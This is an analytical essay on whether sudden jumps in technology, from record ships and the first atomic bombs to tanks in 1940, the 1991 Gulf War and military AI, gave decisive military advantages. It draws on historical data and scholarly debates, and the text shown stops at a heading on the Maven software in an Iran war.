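Jumps in the size of very large objects may happen entirely because someone is willing to pay for them. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022) excludes many record ships and buildings from its list of major advances because their builders mostly used existing materials and methods. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the ship *Great Eastern* largely because he thought it was a good idea. In the AI Impacts data, trends in the size of objects had more than five jumps each, compared with about two for trends in general.

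### Records without results, and results without records

The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it was a commercial failure. Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but that route never had enough traffic to justify the voyage. It ran on the Atlantic instead and could not compete with other ships in speed or performance. According to Grace, its owners never filled the cargo holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it in 1864. It was most useful afterwards, when it laid the second Atlantic telegraph cable.

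In 1918, German crews used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells reached a record altitude of about 25 miles. The shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, the jump in altitude reflects what the German army wanted in 1918 more than any advance in gunnery.

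The first Atlantic cable was an advance in something people wanted. It carried its first official message, a short religious greeting, on 18 August 1858, after engineers had sent 128 others, mostly as tests. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that the greeting took about 17 hours. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10. A fast ship took about nine days to cross. Grace reckons that at the pace of the Queen's message, a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. At the pace of Buchanan's reply, the limit would have been about 3,200 words.

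The cable also failed within weeks, and investors would not pay for another attempt until 1864. A forecaster who called it revolutionary in August 1858 would have been right about telegraphy but would have picked the wrong cable. The 1866 cable lasted and put the two continents in regular contact.

Korzekwa thinks that the first version of a new technology is nearly always poor and that rapid improvement follows. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first nonstop transatlantic flight, by Alcock and Brown, ended in a crash landing in Ireland. In his view, designers of a first version concentrate on the one feature needed to make it work and neglect the rest. The clearest exception he knows of is the atomic bomb, whose designers had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials. He presents these patterns as impressions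 and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

An important advance can also produce no jump. The researchers expected penicillin to show up in the figures for syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated. American deaths from syphilis did fall steeply, but Grace reports that the fastest drop came slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely, and that no single step in the decline equalled ten years of earlier progress. An older drug already worked, though patients hated taking it. Among patients who took their medicine, penicillin seems to have been little more effective, and its main advantage was being much easier to tolerate. Figures for other conditions, such as deaths from infected wounds, might look quite different.

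Jumps occur mostly in measures of secondary features. In AI Impacts' tally, 16 trends tracked a feature of some product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, and averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends came closer to measuring what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. These averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference has a plausible explanation. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* proposes that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones.

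The atomic bomb does not appear to have brought a sudden jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of equivalent explosive. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the latter figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the casing and everything else in a finished bomb.

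But air forces cared about more than cost per ton. A bomber carrying ten tons of TNT would need 2,000 flights to deliver the explosive power of one 20-kiloton atomic bomb. The bomb's high power per weight let the United States threaten a city with a single aircraft, and for four years no other country had the bomb. Whether a measure counts as a mere feature depends on what the user is trying to do.

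### Estimating a base rate

At least one large robust jump appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on the chance that a typical technology will jump, because the team had looked for jumps and paid people to suggest them. The ten events also amount to fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, since four of them come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

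A narrow measure makes jumps more likely. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts only systems that could send 140 characters across the ocean, a length the researchers chose somewhat arbitrarily, so it leaves out decades of telegraphy on land. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of information a system can carry by the distance, and found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. According to a later notice, the data contain uncorrected errors that probably do not affect this conclusion. Similarly, the altitude record for man-made objects jumped six times after 1783, but the record for people has jumped by more than ten years only once since 1800, with Gagarin's flight, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022).

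The 32% also covers the whole period for which the researchers had data, sometimes thousands of years. Averaged across trends, the chance of a large robust jump was about 0.1% a year, or about 2% over 20 years for a single trend. The rate for modern technology could well be higher, because most of the jumps came after 1800, although better records may explain part of that. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

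In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind, 50 technologies whose histories have their own Wikipedia articles. He gave a short verdict on each. For example, he thought aviation had a big discontinuity with the Wright brothers and roller coasters probably had none. He judged that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, equivalent to 24% of the technologies on the list.

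He then guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to about 10%. A little evidence supports the guess, since AI Impacts had examined eight of the technologies on his list and found large robust jumps in three. Big jumps had come on average 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later, so he put the yearly chance of a big jump at about 1% for a technology that has one at all. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year, the same as the AI Impacts average.

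The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sempere's verdicts rest mostly on reading Wikipedia and he suspected himself of seeing too many jumps. The two averages also cover different periods. The AI Impacts average includes long stretches of ancient history, while his begins in 1750. For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large robust jump, with a 2% chance of it happening each year if there is to be one, but admitted that he had no principled method for doing so. These figures imply about a 10% chance of a jump at some point in 20 years. A jump just as AI reaches human ability would be less likely. Image recognition, the only AI trend besides chess that Grace reports on, had no jump of ten years either.

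Progress can exceed a forecast without a large jump if the trend becomes steeper. In a quick count, Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. By Korzekwa's figures, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. The first laser was too dim to produce a spot that anyone could photograph for publication, so a forecaster who judged the technology by its first demonstration would have missed the rapid improvement that followed.

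## Industrial production and the first atomic bombs

A new weapon does nothing in a war until its owner has built some, and how much it does then depends heavily on how many. A rough formula is:

total effect = number made × share delivered × effect of each one delivered

In a long campaign, the number made is the opening stock plus later production, so the production rate can matter more than the stock. An army that starts with 100 missiles and makes 10 a month can fire 220 in a year, while one that starts with 20 and makes 50 a month can fire 620. Because the terms multiply, a huge figure for one can't make up for a tiny figure for another. The formula also slightly overstates the effect of large arsenals, since attackers usually hit the most valuable targets first and each later weapon achieves less.

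### The V-2

In September 1944 Germany began firing the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. It came closer than any bomber to fulfilling Baldwin's prediction, because nobody could stop it in flight.

Military Analysis (2013), a blog, puts the number of V-2s built at 6,048, and Weapons and Warfare, another military history site, puts the number launched at 3,200, or 53%. Each carried a one-tonne warhead, so the whole campaign could have delivered at most 3,200 tonnes (about 3,500 American tons), even if every missile launched had hit a worthwhile target. Allied air forces dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. The V-2s therefore carried about 0.13% of the Allied total, less than three days' bombing at the average rate for the whole war. The roughly 1,400 V-2s fired at Britain killed about 2,750 civilians, or about two per missile.

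The cost is harder to estimate. Military Analysis quotes a figure of $3 billion for the V-2 and the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb, against $1.9 billion for the Manhattan Project. A V-2 cost 100,000 marks in January 1944 and 50,000 by March 1945, so 6,000 of them would have cost 300 to 600 million marks, or $120 million to $240 million at the pre-war rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar. Development, factories, launch sites and the V-1 would have to account for more than nine-tenths of the $3 billion. That is possible, but wartime exchange rates are so unreliable that the comparison with the Manhattan Project is only a rough guess.

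The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American study of the air war, calculated that making V-weapons in 1944–45 used as many resources as making 24,000 fighters, according to Weapons and Warfare. This comparison doesn't depend on an exchange rate. Germany was then building 36,000 aircraft a year, so 24,000 fighters equaled eight months' output. Germany could not have used all those fighters, because by then it was short of fuel and trained pilots. The Allies also had to use resources to counter the V-weapons. Their air forces dropped about 122,000 tons of bombs in that campaign, 35 times the weight of all the V-2 warheads launched, although most of the bombing was directed at the V-1.

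The V-2 was so expensive that it needed a far more powerful warhead to be worth firing. The atomic bomb that destroyed Nagasaki exploded with the force of about 22,000 tons of TNT, roughly seven times the combined weight of all the V-2 warheads launched in the war.

### A very small stockpile

The atomic bomb is a much harder case for anyone who doubts forecasts of decisive weapons. It was a discontinuity in explosive power, and only the United States had it from July 1945 until August 1949. Bernard Baruch, who advised President Harry Truman on nuclear questions, thought that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book on nuclear coercion, gives his remark as an early example of a belief that is still common.

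Few people knew how few atomic bombs the United States had to back its demands, because the government kept the size of the stockpile secret for decades. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, dates the release of the early figures to 1993. They appear in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

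| Year | Atomic bombs | Combined power (tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40,000 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180,000 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260,000 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250,000 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190,000 |

*Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, by the American environmental group NRDC, gives higher figures of 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235. The two series conflict less than they seem to, because NRDC counted at the end of each year, while an official history, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*, dates the official counts for 1946 to 1948 to 30 June. From 1946 on, each NRDC figure falls between two successive official ones, as expected for a growing stockpile, so only the 1945 figures plainly disagree.

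Even the official numbers overstate what the air force could have used, because they count nuclear cores, not assembled weapons. David Lilienthal chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme in January 1947. He later recalled inheriting one bomb that was "probably operable". Truman was shocked when he learned the true state of the stockpile in April 1947.

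Shortages affected every stage of production. Many of the scientists and technicians had gone home after the war, uranium ore was scarce, and only one of the three plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, was fully working when the commission arrived. The bombs were essentially handmade laboratory devices that weighed about 10,000 pounds each, and specialists had to assemble each one before use. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that as late as 1947 the armed forces had no teams who could assemble even the few bombs they had.

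Ordinary bombers could not carry the first atomic bombs. According to the National WWII Museum's *Delivering the Atomic Bombs*, engineers had to rebuild the B-29's bomb bay and fit it with a stronger release mechanism.

Better bomb designs eventually contributed more to the stockpile than repairs to the old plants. American scientists tested new designs in three explosions in the Pacific in April and May 1948, one of which had the power of 49,000 tons of TNT. The tests led to a bomb that factories could mass-produce from standard components. By the Department of Energy's count, the United States built 4 bombs in 1947, 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. A forecaster who extrapolated from output in 1946 and 1947 would have badly underestimated production over the next two years.

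### What the war plans expected

Nuclear Secrecy Blog reports that in September 1945, when there was material on hand for perhaps one or two bombs, the air force asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. In December 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set a requirement of 400 by the beginning of 1953. The Office of the Secretary of Defense explains that the chiefs derived this number from expected ore deliveries and planned production, so it at least partly reflected what the factories could make. American Diplomacy, however, describes 400 as the number needed to defeat the Soviet Union.

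Under the first joint plan for a war with the Soviet Union, approved in May 1948, Allied troops would not seriously try to hold Western Europe. They would fall back to the Rhine and then retreat to French and Italian ports for evacuation, while bombers attacked Soviet industry. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* (Condit, 1996) describes how a plan of January 1949, codenamed TROJAN, added a list of targets in 70 Soviet cities. Destroying them would take 133 atomic bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The first strike, by the ninth day of the war, would use only 20 to 25.

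A committee under the air force general H. R. Harmon then estimated what those 133 bombs would achieve. It expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by 30 to 40%, and as many as 2.7 million people to die. But it thought the Soviet army would still be able to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, until fuel shortages made the advance harder to sustain. The committee also thought the bombing would unite the Soviet people and strengthen their will to fight. It still concluded that no other weapon could do such serious damage so quickly, and that the advantages of using atomic bombs early would outweigh everything else.

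Physics explains part of the gap between the bomb's power and its expected results. The area that a blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy released, because the energy spreads in three dimensions and a city covers only two. A 25,000-ton bomb therefore flattens about as much ground as 855 perfectly spaced one-ton bombs (25,000 to the power of two-thirds). The 50 bombs of 1948 averaged 25,000 tons each. Together they had almost half the energy of all the bombs that the Allies dropped in the European war, but they could flatten only as much ground as about 43,000 perfectly spaced one-ton bombs, or 1.6% of the Allied tonnage. The area comparison understates their military value, since many ordinary bombs missed their targets and atomic bombs also kill by heat and radiation, but the energy comparison greatly overstates it.

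The Harmon committee assumed that the bombs would reach their targets. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, was certain that they would. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, objected that nobody knew enough about Soviet air defences to say so. Both men had budgets at stake, so neither was neutral. As an illustration, if 70% of the bombs had got through, 93 of TROJAN's 133 would have reached their targets.

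By December 1949 the planners had more bombs to work with, and they wanted to drop 292 in the first three months of a war. They still expected a long war that armies would have to finish. Allied armies would return to Western Europe after about two years, with some 41 American divisions, in an invasion much like those of the Second World War.

### What the monopoly bought

Japan's surrender is the best evidence that the atomic bomb could settle a war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered five days later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* notes that people still debate whether the bombs were necessary.

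In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued that the Soviet Union's entry into the war, between the two atomic bombings, did more than the bombs to bring about Japan's surrender. Japan's leaders had already refused to surrender after dozens of their cities burned. They had hoped that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms, and the Soviet attack on Manchuria ended that hope. Critics, including the historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank, give more weight to the bomb. Emperor Hirohito told the foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the war had to end, and he referred to a new and cruel bomb in his surrender broadcast. But in a message to the armed forces two days after the broadcast, he cited the Soviet attack and did not mention the bomb, which supports Hasegawa's argument.

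The two shocks came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. But even if the atomic bombs were the deciding factor, Japan was already losing badly when they fell. The American navy had cut off its supplies, and Allied aircraft had dropped 160,800 tons of bombs on its home islands, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). Japan's surrender is therefore weak evidence of what a few dozen atomic bombs would have done to an undefeated Soviet Union.

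The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not prevent the Soviet Union from closing the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948. The United States had about 50 bombs at the time, and the Soviet Union had none. American B-29s flew to Britain during the crisis, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly may have discouraged Soviet pilots from shooting down transport aircraft, but the success of the airlift is enough to explain why the blockade ended.

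The Soviet Union exploded a nuclear device in late August 1949. American planners had correctly assumed that it would not have an atomic bomb before July of that year. The American stockpile did not pass 400 bombs until 1951, so the United States lost its monopoly before it had as many bombs as its generals wanted. Norris adds that the Soviet Union eventually matched each later American advance too, including the hydrogen bomb and more accurate missiles.

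### Coercion with nuclear weapons

Four years of one country's history can't show whether nuclear weapons generally help a state get its way. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 cases in which one state threatened another to make it change course. According to the reviews that Trager and colleagues collect, states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time and states without them about 32%. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16% of the time.

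Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats are a poor way to extract concessions because they are hard to believe. A strong state can usually get what it wants with conventional forces. Using a nuclear weapon would enrage other countries and might encourage them to build their own, and the demand is rarely important enough to justify that. They do think nuclear weapons are good at deterring attacks.

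Kyle Beardsley, one of the reviewers, objects that states choose whether to build nuclear weapons. If states that already struggle to coerce others are the ones that build them, or if having them leads a state to demand more, a low success rate would not be evidence about the weapons themselves. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that nuclear states did not generally make larger demands, and had no advantage in either high-stakes or low-stakes crises when the two were analyzed separately. They also examined disputes in which a state acquired the bomb partway through. Beardsley also objects that failing to find a benefit does not show that there is none, which is harder to answer.

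Dan Reiter, another reviewer, accepts that nuclear coercion usually fails but thinks it could work when the stakes are very high and the demand is to restore an earlier situation, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that the state with the larger arsenal has an advantage in a crisis between nuclear powers. Overt nuclear threats are rare, and the book has only 19 cases, so the evidence about them is thin. The 16% figure also has limited bearing on 1945 to 1949, because it includes cases where the opponent had no bomb of its own but had a nuclear-armed ally. It is good evidence against Baruch's confidence, but it doesn't measure what a lone nuclear power could have extracted.

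### A monopoly left unused

Defenders of the bomb's decisive power can answer that the United States never really tried to exploit it. In November 1948 Truman approved a policy that ruled out starting a war with the Soviet Union. He had already refused to let the armed forces keep the bombs, telling Defense Secretary James Forrestal that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one. He also asked for a war plan without atomic weapons, partly because he doubted Americans would accept their use for aggression. But Forrestal later gave that plan low priority, and Truman said he would order an atomic attack if he had to.

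The small size of the stockpile was also partly a choice. After learning how few bombs he had, Truman reaffirmed the existing rate of production. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995) dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, more than two years after Hiroshima, and tight budgets slowed the buildup even then. By 1961 the United States had 22,229 nuclear weapons, which shows how much an industrial economy could produce once its government was willing to pay.

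A larger arsenal might well have been decisive in a war. If each batch of 133 bombs destroyed 35% of the remaining Soviet industry, in line with the Harmon estimate, three batches (399 bombs) would destroy about 73% (1 − 0.65³). Few states could fight for long after that. But the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe first, and the United States would have needed enough crews and modified aircraft to deliver three times as many bombs.

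It is much less certain that more bombs would have won concessions without a war. The effect of a threat depends on what the opponent believes, and the number of bombs was so secret that in 1949 even the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy didn't know it. Unless Soviet spies had found out, Stalin could not have known in 1947 that there were only 13. If he discounted American threats, it was probably because he doubted that Truman would carry them out, and a few hundred more bombs would not necessarily have changed his mind.

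## Organisation, training and doctrine in the use of new weapons

In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many of them were better. Germany still defeated France in six weeks. A forecast based only on the weapons each side has can't explain that result, because it leaves out soldiers' training, how an army groups its weapons, and its doctrine, the ideas about how to fight that it teaches its officers.

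### France in 1940

Germany attacked with about 2,445 tanks, while estimates for France range from 3,383 to 4,071. The Allies had almost twice as many artillery pieces as the Germans. Many of the German tanks were light Panzer Is and IIs, and the Panzer I was armed only with machine guns. The best French medium tank, the SOMUA S35, had a 47 mm gun and up to 47 mm of armour, but France had built only about 440.

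Germany had more aircraft, by one count 5,638 against fewer than 2,935. The historian Adam Tooze, interviewed in *Germany's new form of war*, calls this superiority slight and attributes it largely to Germany's decision to commit its whole air force to the opening assault.

German tanks carried radios, so a commander could redirect a unit while it was moving. French tanks often lacked them. The commander of a French S35 also had to aim and fire the gun, which left him less time to watch the battle. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* credits General Heinz Guderian with ordering the German radios and counts them as a decisive advantage in fast-moving warfare.

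The Germans also grouped their tanks in armoured divisions that had their own infantry and artillery. They sent seven of their ten armoured divisions through the Ardennes, a wooded region that French commanders considered nearly impassable for a large force. The French distributed many of their tanks among infantry units. Suppose, for example, that one army spreads 3,000 tanks evenly over ten sectors, while its opponent has only 2,400 but puts 1,500 of them in one sector. The smaller force then has five times as many tanks as the larger one where it attacks.

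French tanks could match German ones when they fought together. At Gembloux in Belgium on 14 and 15 May, a French force with about 400 tanks stopped a German one with about 600. But the main German breakthrough was at Sedan, about 60 miles to the south. *Blitzkrieg*, a New York Journal of Books review of a history by Lloyd Clark, suggests that the French could have seriously disrupted or even stopped the German advance if they had concentrated their tanks in the same way. It adds that German generals had far more freedom to make their own decisions than French generals did.

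Frieser (2013) argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in German in 1995, that the German army's way of using tanks did not make its victory over France in 1940 inevitable. He considers both armies and both campaign plans sound, and attributes the outcome to how well each side carried out its plan. He also describes the German attack as a gamble. The army's high command had doubted that tanks could race ahead without waiting for the infantry, and its first plan aimed only to push the Allies back to the River Somme. If French aircraft had caught the German columns on the narrow Ardennes roads, historians might now consider it foolish to have concentrated so many tanks in one place.

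Quarterly Review objects that Frieser leaves too much to chance, since the Germans put radios in their tanks deliberately. Both points can be true, because good organisation made a quick victory possible but the Germans also needed their opponents to react slowly. Tooze notes that infantry and artillery did much of the fighting at Sedan, in a fairly conventional way, so a forecaster who concluded in the summer of 1940 that tanks now decided wars would have learned the wrong lesson.

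### Why so few coalition soldiers died in 1991

The role of skill is also disputed in the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead in technology. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) tries to explain why the coalition lost so few people. By Biddle's count, 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 dead (Aschenbrenner's figure is 292). That is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its one-sided victory of 1967. Analysts had tried hard to predict the losses, but the best published forecast was three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

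Biddle rejected the two usual explanations for the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War, superior technology and Iraqi incompetence. If technology alone had protected coalition troops, those with older equipment should have suffered more. But two divisions of US Marines, mostly with tanks from the 1960s, lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the modern M1A1 tank usually lost mock battles against a resident force simulating Soviet-made T-72s, although the resident force's familiarity with the ground, where it fights all year, may partly explain those results.

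Iraqi incompetence is not enough to explain the coalition's low loss rate in the 1991 Gulf War either. Israel in 1967 and Britain in the Falklands in 1982 also fought much less skilled opponents, and their loss rates were at least ten times higher than the coalition's. The coalition's ground troops also still faced opposition after the air attacks. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them fought back.

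His main case study is the battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, when an American cavalry regiment advanced through a sandstorm into a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. One troop, with nine M1 tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles, hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

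The Iraqis had made bad mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop a shell, and in a flat desert it showed the Americans where to aim. Their forward observation posts gave no warning, and an Iraqi lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off. Weeks of bombing had taught crews to stay out of their tanks and to run for shelter when they heard explosions, so many of the tanks were empty when the Americans opened fire.

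Researchers had reconstructed the battle minute by minute in a computer simulation, which let Biddle change one thing at a time. The Americans' advantages in the model were control of the air and thermal sights that let them see through the sandstorm.

| Change from the real battle | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig their tanks in properly | 5 |
| Iraqi observation posts give warning | about 2 |
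| Iraqis do both | almost 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| No thermal sights, and Iraqi posts give warning | 39 |
| No thermal sights and no control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out in small groups | more than 25 |

Correcting both Iraqi mistakes raised American losses from 2 to almost 50, more than 70% of the attacking force. If the effects had simply added up, losses would have risen to only about 5. The combined effect was so much larger because either mistake alone was enough for the Americans to exploit. Thermal sights let them see more than 1,600 metres farther than the Iraqis in the storm, but a tank in a deep enough pit could stay hidden until the Americans were close. This helped only if the tank's crew were inside and ready.

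Biddle concluded that technology and skill multiply each other's effects. Advanced weapons do more damage than older ones to an army that makes mistakes, but achieve much less against one that makes few. He expected new technology to widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies without greatly changing the outcome when two skilled armies fight. He later suspected that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment.

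The model gave the Iraqis American standards of gunnery, maintenance and teamwork unless Biddle changed them, so the figure of almost 50 describes highly trained soldiers with Iraqi weapons, not the actual Iraqi army with better trenches. The US Army's own simulations assumed that the Iraqis dug shallower pits, and produced losses closer to those for correcting a single mistake. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on the assumed depth of the pits.

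Biddle answered his critics in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997). Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts complained that he had generalised from a computer model of one short battle and left out air power. They thought the coalition had won because it knew much more about what was happening on the battlefield. Biddle replied that the simulations took up about eight of his 40 pages and that the rest drew on evidence from the whole war. That is fair, but only the simulations quantify the interaction, and they do cover only one battle.

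Daryl Press objected that the coalition had so much of both technology and skill that either would have been enough. In the battle at Burqan, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. In the battle at Wadi Al Batin, he thought the M1's armour had protected its crews even at close range. Biddle answered that repelling a clumsy attack is far easier than assaulting prepared positions. He added that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi Al Batin had scored no more than 11 hits, yet the Iraqis knocked out four M1s. He also said Press had explained a lopsided victory rather than an unprecedentedly low death rate.

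Press's question may matter more than Biddle's for predicting who will win a future war. If Press is right, the coalition's technology would have beaten Iraq even without its advantage in skill. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, nevertheless credits the superior training and equipment of American and British ground troops. Neither account shows what the same weapons would have done to an army as skilled as the coalition's. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) observes that Chinese military writers mainly took the war as a lesson in combining services and new technology, and paid less attention to skill.

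The Gulf War is therefore a poor guide to the value of a lead in superintelligence, since the coalition's lead in weapons helped so much partly because Iraq used its army so badly. The simulations still give Aschenbrenner some support. Removing the Americans' two technological advantages raised their losses from 2 to 40, even though the Iraqis still made both mistakes.

### What it takes to adopt a new weapon

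Some armies are better able than others to learn new methods. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed that a military innovation's financial intensity and the organisational capital it demands determine how it spreads. Financial intensity is how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Organisational capital is an organisation's capacity to change how it works. An armed force has more of it if it experiments, defines its purpose broadly and has not spent decades perfecting an older method.

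An expensive innovation that fits existing habits should spread to whoever can afford it, while a cheap one that disrupts those habits may be adopted by new organisations rather than rich, established ones. Horowitz's example of a cheap but disruptive innovation is suicide bombing, which some long-established militant groups never adopted.

To use aircraft carriers well, navies needed to reorganise as well as spend money. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the newly formed Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and many admirals thought of carriers mainly as scouts for battleships. The United States and Japan did more to develop carriers as a striking force. In the 1920s American crews roughly tripled the number of aircraft that their small experimental carrier, the *Langley*, could operate, largely by changing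 how they handled planes on deck. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 with six carriers sailing together. Most other countries never built a comparable fleet, and Horowitz argues that the leaders kept their advantage for so long because carriers were expensive and also required difficult reorganisation.

Horowitz's theory works best for a recognisable innovation that a navy either adopts or doesn't. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, affect armed forces differently. These technologies are used across most sectors and need many further inventions to deliver their benefits. The electric dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884. Over several decades, armies and navies then found separate uses for electricity, including searchlights, wireless, aiming systems for naval guns and the motors that drove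 submarines underwater. Another use, the radios in Guderian's tanks, came almost 70 years after the dynamo.

Electricity also made factories more productive, so a country could build more weapons, including weapons with no electrical parts. Ding and Dafoe expect such technologies to change military power broadly and slowly. They also expect countries with strong civilian industries in the technology to have an advantage, because an army needs engineers, suppliers and infrastructure for each new use.

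Russia illustrates the last point. Its forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it had a weak electrical industry and could not exploit electricity as fully as Britain did. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia was also poorer and less industrialised in general, which could explain the gap without a theory specific to electricity. To separate the two explanations, Ding and Dafoe compare how quickly Britain and Russia adopted submarines, a narrower technology.

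Other scholars had expected general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps, because private companies develop them and anyone can buy them fairly cheaply. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying the technology is easier than putting it to use. One historical case cannot settle the question, and the answer depends heavily on which technologies count as general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft, for example, which some economists include. If AI resembles electricity, its military effects could take decades to appear in full, and the country with the best model might gain less than the one with the most engineers who know how to use AI.

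### Cheap prediction and human judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay apply similar reasoning to individual decisions in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They describe AI as a tool that lowers the cost of prediction, by which they mean using data to fill in missing information, such as whether an object in a photograph is a tank. A decision also requires data and judgement. Judgement here means deciding what matters and how bad each kind of error would be. When one input becomes cheaper, people use more of it and need more of the inputs that go with it, so cheaper prediction raises the value of good data and human judgement.

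If software gives a 90% chance that a building is a military headquarters, an officer deciding whether to bomb it must still judge how much the headquarters matters and who will die if the building is something else. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data are good and everyone agrees on the goal, as in some kinds of logistics. They warn of "premature automation" where the goal is clear but the data are poor.

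Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that commercial AI benefits from plentiful data, many chances to practise and enforceable rules, all of which are scarcer in war. He revives the computer scientist David Parnas's 1980s objection to the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The software could not have been tested under realistic conditions, yet it would have had to work the first time, against decoys and missiles whose characteristics the enemy could change that day.

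AI has changed a good deal since Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote. By late 2026 the leading systems could often complete, without help, software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This requires a system to break the job into parts, choose which problems to tackle first and detect its own mistakes. Such systems are no longer well described as a source of single predictions that people then act on, and they can do some of the work that used to need human judgement.

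A narrower version of their claim still holds, because someone has to decide what the system should try to achieve and which risks are acceptable, even if the system is good at everything after that. But one person can set goals for many systems, so human judgement could become more valuable while far fewer people exercise it. The argument about data remains more convincing. A programming agent can run its code, see whether it works and try again if it doesn't, but an officer who attacks the wrong building gets no second attempt and may not find out about the mistake for days.

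Lindsay joked that war "at machine speed" was always ten years away. Less than three years later, the United States used AI-enabled software to plan attacks much faster than its staff could have by hand.

### Maven in the Iran war

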